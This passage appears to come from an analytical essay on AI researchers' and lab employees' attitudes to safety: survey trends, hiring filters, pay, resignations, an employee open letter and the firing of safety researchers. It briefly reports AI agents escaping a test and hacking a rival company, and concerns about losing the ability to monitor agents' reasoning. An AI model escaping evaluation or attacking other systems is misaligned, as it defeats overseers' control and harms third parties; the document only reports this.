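The share who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share who wanted slower progress did not change. Since 72% favoured more safety research and 34% favoured a slower pace, at least 38% wanted more safety research but not a slower pace. Over the same period, the shares who were substantially or extremely concerned about false information and about the manipulation of public opinion fell by two or three points.

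AI researchers surveyed in 2023 read computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why a highly capable system might pursue the wrong goals. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

### After December 2024

More recent polls seem to show a sharp turn toward caution about AI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 55% wanted to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI, compared with 34% in AI Impacts' last survey. Most experts in Pew's 2025 survey expected AI to be good for the economy and medical care, but there was no area in which most practitioners in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* expected an overall benefit.

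But the surveys in each of these comparisons sampled different people and asked different questions. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about progress in general. Playtech reports that 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Pew's "experts" and the later study's "practitioners" could have differed just as much if both groups had been surveyed at the same time.

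There is still good reason to expect a period effect. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future, a few months after AI agents at OpenAI had hacked into a rival company. No survey has yet asked researchers AI Impacts' question about safety research since these events. The next survey to ask it will show whether the share has moved from 72%, but by itself it won't show whose opinions changed.

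### Asking the same people twice

The only published attempt to re-interview AI Impacts' respondents concerns forecasts. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues went back in 2019 to a small group who had taken part in 2016. In 2016, the group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that could do every task by 2062. In 2019, that date moved to 2076. The full 2019 sample, mostly new people, gave 2060, almost the same as the 2061 of the full 2016 sample. Comparing only the full samples would have missed the apparent 14-year shift toward a later date among those who answered twice.

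Both numbers are uncertain. The change within the panel was not statistically significant, probably because the panel was so small, and the full 2019 sample forecast a slightly different milestone, machines able to do "every or almost every" task that people can. The panel members also moved several of their short-term forecasts earlier. Still, the cross-section and the panel suggested different conclusions.

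The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel for forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters every month. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact in those nine months. The panel shows that busy experts will answer repeated surveys, but it does not measure their values, and many of its members don't build AI.

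Severin Field's survey was one of two smaller efforts to test whether arguments change researchers' minds. The short texts it included barely changed respondents' opinions, but the sample was so small that the survey could have missed a modest shift. Someone who has thought about neural networks for ten years is also unlikely to change their view after reading a few paragraphs, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of spending a year in a safety-minded research group.

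In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers at length about the risks of advanced AI and presented the main arguments to them. When Gates contacted them again some months later, some reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and fewer reported a change in their work. One would expect this if obstacles keep people from acting on their beliefs. But the researchers were reporting to the person who had argued with them, and some may have exaggerated the effect out of politeness. There was also no similar group who had talked to Gates about something else, so it is unclear how many would have become more concerned anyway, especially since ChatGPT was released at the end of that year.

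### What a panel of AI researchers could find out

A proper panel study would ask the same several hundred researchers the same questions about values, risk beliefs and safety priorities every year, and would keep following them when they changed jobs. If 70% wanted more safety research in two successive years, the panel might show that 60% had said so both times, 10% had stopped saying so and 10% had started. A fifth of the field would have changed their minds, but two cross-sectional surveys would show only that the total had stayed at 70%.

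Researchers who change jobs would be the most useful cases. Suppose 60% of those who stay at universities favour delaying a risky release, compared with 40% of those who have moved to AI companies. If the second group was already at 40% before leaving, the companies attracted or chose people who were less inclined to favour delay. If it was at 60% and fell to 40% within two years of leaving, while those who stayed did not change, something about the job probably altered their priorities. The yearly answers might also show whether their estimates of the danger fell before their support for delay did, which would mean the job had influenced them by changing their beliefs. If they thought AI was as dangerous as before but wanted to release it anyway, the job influenced them in some other way.

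A panel survey may lose researchers who join secretive companies, because they may stop answering. If the people who drop out are also those whose views changed most, the field will look more stable than it is. The organisers would also have to recruit new entrants to the field every year, or the panel would become a study of one ageing cohort. Repeated questioning can also make people think harder about AI risk than they otherwise would.

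AI Impacts could start tracking changes in individual researchers' views at low cost, because it already writes to many of the same people for each survey. If half of its 2,778 respondents from 2023 had published at the six venues again, and a tenth of that half had replied to the next survey, about 140 people would have answered both. The true number may be higher, because previous respondents are probably more willing to reply than others. With their permission, AI Impacts could have used a private code to link each person's two sets of answers and count how many had changed their minds about safety research.

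## Hiring, pay and dissent at the leading AI companies

A company can come to hold people with similar values without changing anyone's mind. Some people are likelier than others to apply for a job there, to get it and to stay. Organisational psychologists call these filters attraction, selection and attrition, and their effects multiply. If the odds that a potential recruit holds some value are o, the odds among the company's staff are

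o × a × h × s

where a is how many times as likely people with the value are to apply as people without it, h is the same ratio for getting hired after applying, and s is the ratio for staying.

Suppose 30% of AI engineers would put safety ahead of a quick release, and these engineers are twice as likely as others to apply to a certain company and 1.5 times as likely to pass its interviews. The odds that a new recruit puts safety first are then 30/70 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.29, so 56% of recruits do. If 20% of this group leave each year but only 10% of their colleagues do, the group's share of that intake falls to 47% after three years. The leading companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate the real ratios, but journalists have described parts of the process, most fully at Anthropic.

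### A question about the share price

Anthropic openly tries to recruit people who care about its mission. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found a more safety-focused company, and the company tells applicants on its careers page that everyone is there for the mission. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a news report from August 2026, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script.

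Unlike most of the survey questions about safety, this one involves a specific financial sacrifice. But candidates give up nothing by saying they would accept it, and saying so may help them get the job. On Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, one candidate described admitting that they would not be happy with worthless stock, and wrote that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 40 would truly accept the loss. Of the other 60, half admit that they would mind, and the company rejects them, while the other half pretend. The share of sincere people rises from 40% of candidates to 57% of the 70 who pass, but every recruit who cares more about money was willing to hide it. If all 60 learn the right answer in advance, everybody passes and the share stays at 40%. Candidates can already read about the question online, and some pay thousands of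 dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies.

Two former employees told Axios that the question was not always part of the interview, and posts on Blind mention it from 2025. Amodei has also wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter. He has reason to, because a company that makes its staff rich will attract people who join for the money. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei spends a third or more of his working time on the culture of the company, which had 2,500 employees in February 2026. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour about strategy, the industry and geopolitics.

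It is hard to tell from outside how well this works. The blogger thezvi's impression from conversations, described in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, is that there is more understanding of the risks among Anthropic's technical staff than at rival companies, but that much of the company is relying on its own competence to muddle through. Amodei also does not mention a possible drawback of hiring for shared values, which is that people who joined because they trust the leadership may accept its reasons for a compromise too easily.

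### Shares and staff numbers

Pay at these companies includes shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October 2026, according to thezvi, in *AI #192*. Suppose Priya, the speech recognition researcher with an offer from a leading AI company, accepts and receives shares worth $4 million. A three-month delay that lowers the price by 5% would cost her $200,000. Ines and Tomas had no such stake in their hospital tool. For Priya the condition for favouring delay becomes

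w × p × r × H > C + g

where g is the weight she gives to her own loss.

A share listing could discourage or encourage dissent. Until Priya can sell her shares, her wealth depends on the company's success and perhaps on her staying. Once she has sold, she can afford to resign and say why. Amodei has pledged to give away 80% of his wealth, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because he would have more to give if the share price were high.

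Staff numbers are a rough guide to what the companies pay for. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Mint in March 2026. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

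Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It defined safety broadly, to include alignment, security and the protection of users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders in programmes that reward people for finding bugs. It could still have missed many safety employees, because "member of technical staff" is a common job title that doesn't show what someone works on.

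OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that Glass.ai's estimate was too low, but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic argued that all its key teams do safety work and that the figure "materially understates" how many people are employed to reduce risk. This is plausible, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team. But even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety workers, the true share would be about 10%.

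A small share of staff in safety research does not prove that a company neglects safety. According to the same column, about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Headcount also leaves out the computing power that safety researchers need. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, then dissolved the team within a year. What happened to that promise is arguably better evidence of the company's priorities than the number of people on the team.

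### Who leaves

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, Coxon describes his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Events such as the July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, had convinced him that the technology was advancing faster than the companies' ability to control it. By his account, his estimate of the danger rose, but he does not describe a change in what he cares about.

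Other people who left in 2026 had different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and warned that it was tuning its models to keep users engaged at the expense of their welfare. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October over the industry's safety culture, and thezvi describes Robinson's worries as mostly about ordinary harms, not extinction. Counting all three as leaving "over safety" would combine different meanings of the word.

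People who leave one AI company often join another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to the start-up Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Such moves concentrate cautious people at some companies without changing how many the industry employs. Safety leaders can also stop doing safety work without resigning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the head of OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks became an intern on a healthcare team in 2025, and that OpenAI had moved his predecessor to research on AI reasoning.

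These cases are examples of attrition but are not enough to measure it. If a tenth of 11,000 employees left in a year, 1,100 people would have left, and the public would hear from very few of them. Someone who quits because the company is too cautious, or because a rival pays more, has less reason to publish a warning. To estimate s, an outsider would need to know how many cautious and less cautious people worked there in the first place.

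### What more than a thousand employees signed

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask for a pause.

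| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | The Next Web and a copy of the list |
| 29 July | 1,171, then 1,224 | The statement's website, then thezvi |
| Early October | 1,386 | Jasmine Wang, a signatory at OpenAI |

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the earliest count, so most signatures came within two days. Wang guesses that the signatories represent 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

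A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About one in five Anthropic employees would have signed if the company still had the 2,500 staff it had in February, but it has probably grown since then. The signatories include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers.

Of the 1,134 signatories, 267, or 24%, withheld their names. In the saved list, roughly a third of the signatories at Google did so, compared with a quarter at Anthropic and a sixth at OpenAI. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed the statement, as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports, while Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely. But people had begun signing before the companies responded, and some employees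 may be hiding their names more from strangers on the internet than from their managers.

The signatures show that many insiders think a slowdown might become necessary and that nobody has the means to organise one. They are poor evidence that employees disagree with their companies' leaders, because some of those leaders also signed: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

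The signatures also don't show how fast each person wants to go. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published on thezvi, argues that the letter was deliberately worded to allow for disagreement, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without deciding whether one was due. Some signatories' comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they "don't want a pause".

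People can want a coordinated slowdown but oppose one at their own company without contradicting themselves. This is because the effect of delay, r in the earlier formula, may be close to zero if one company stops alone and large if all of them stop.

After Coxon resigned, staff at several companies urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed, according to the Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. The article draws on a dozen employees, six of whom described the appeals, so it establishes that the appeals happened but not how many colleagues agreed with them.

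### Reasons for staying

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Palisade recorded 22 interviews and initially published 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that figure absurdly high.

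Nanda stays because he believes his research directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that. He also says in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* that the companies would not stop building these systems if he left. This is the argument for joining a company one thinks is dangerous, and it depends on how much his work improves safety compared with how much it speeds up AI development. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. He could agree with Nanda about the danger and still think he would be more useful outside the company.

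Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers they should distrust her because the company pays her. Her warning also applies to Nanda's reason for staying, and a film cannot show whether his research reduces the risk, as he believes it does.

Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, whereas a more typical employee would be a sales manager who never thinks about extinction. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon.

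### The risks of speaking up

In 2024, employees were already worried about the consequences of speaking out. Gladstone AI, a company working for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them told Gladstone in private. One said their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon.

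Gladstone's chief executive said many of these people believed that going public would end their influence over later decisions. If the most worried employees reason this way, they will keep quiet as long as they think they can do some good inside. Gladstone did not name the speakers or their companies, and it is unclear how many of the 200 were company staff, so the report shows little beyond the existence of such fears.

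In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. OpenAI had fired two researchers that April for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the allegation was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

A similar dispute broke out in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to this person to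 disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face hack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property.

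OpenAI's research leaders say that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement, in which they also say the breach went beyond anything in the researchers' own letter and deny that OpenAI has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. The company has not published its evidence.

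The public facts don't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution among people who work on security-sensitive systems. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, but so had hundreds of colleagues who kept their jobs, so signing it is unlikely to be why the three lost theirs. Korbak had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, which supports the company's claim that it tolerates criticism, at least up to a point. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were troublesome. The best test would be whether the company has kept people who handled information the same way but had never criticised it.

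The dismissals could discourage others whatever the motive. Suppose Priya thinks a frank conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her the $4 million in shares. Her expected loss is $80,000, not counting her salary and influence. If she knew exactly which conversations OpenAI's rules allow, she could reduce the risk to nearly zero. The three researchers asked the company to specify which conversations are allowed.

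They also asked it to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion. OpenAI agreed with these recommendations and in November signed agreements with four organisations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Even so, employees who know something embarrassing to the company but have no documents to prove it might see little point in telling Apollo.

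In 2024 Gladstone could quote company staff only anonymously. By autumn 2026 employees were posting estimates of human extinction under their own names, and in September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. General opinions about danger seem to have become much safer to express, at least at some companies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company and for suppressing dissent in other ways. Facts about a particular model or decision may still be trade secrets, and outsiders need those facts to check whether a company is careful. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many employees keep quiet, and neither AIWI's survey nor the Movchan Agency poll can provide one.

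### Do staff restrain their companies?

On one reading, competition overrides whatever the staff value. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic, citing competition and the lack of regulation, dropped its commitment to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. If any company's staff could have prevented such a change, one would expect it to be Anthropic's, because the company asks job applicants about the possibility of its stock becoming worthless.

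But Anthropic's staff may not have wanted to prevent it, if they thought that pausing alone would achieve little. In that case, competition would have affected their beliefs but not their values. Irving disagrees that pausing alone would achieve little. He thinks the companies exaggerate their coordination problem and could simply stop.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff restrain their employers, because companies fear that employees will see them as the villains. That would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. The events of September 2026 fit this argument. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and colleagues pressed their executives to pause. That Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed.

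The timing suggests that pressure from staff had an effect, but staff were not the only people applying it. Coxon's posts had reached a very large audience, members of Congress were calling for investigations and the Hugging Face hack was still recent. Amodei had also asked for tools to pace development in July, before anyone resigned in protest at the hack. Statements are also easy to make, and it would be far stronger evidence of staff influence if a company had cancelled a training run because its researchers refused to work on it.

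The remaining possibility is that concern about safety is good for business. It helps Anthropic recruit, and a warning that a product could endanger humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic lost government contracts for refusing to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, but its Claude app then went to number one in American app stores. Wiblin, who thinks staff pressure works, also reports that the company quietly circulated a draft law under which a government order to halt a dangerous model would expire after 45 days. This behavior would fit a company that mainly wanted a reputation for caution, but also one that sincerely feared clumsy regulation.

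Coxon denies that such fears are a marketing stunt, and his resignation is some evidence for his view, since he gave up his job and then attacked his former employer. It is weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Their concern can be sincere and still help the company sell its products. Sincere concern probably helps more, because applicants and customers quickly notice when concern is faked.

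Decisions that cost a company money and brought it no credit would help distinguish these explanations, but they are hard to find from outside. Axios points out that because Anthropic is still private, it is hard to tell whether its best-known acts of restraint, including limits on access to its Mythos model, reduced its revenue. Once its shares trade publicly, the share price will reflect investors' reaction to each delay within hours, and the employees who told an interviewer that they could live with a falling stock will see any drop as it happens.
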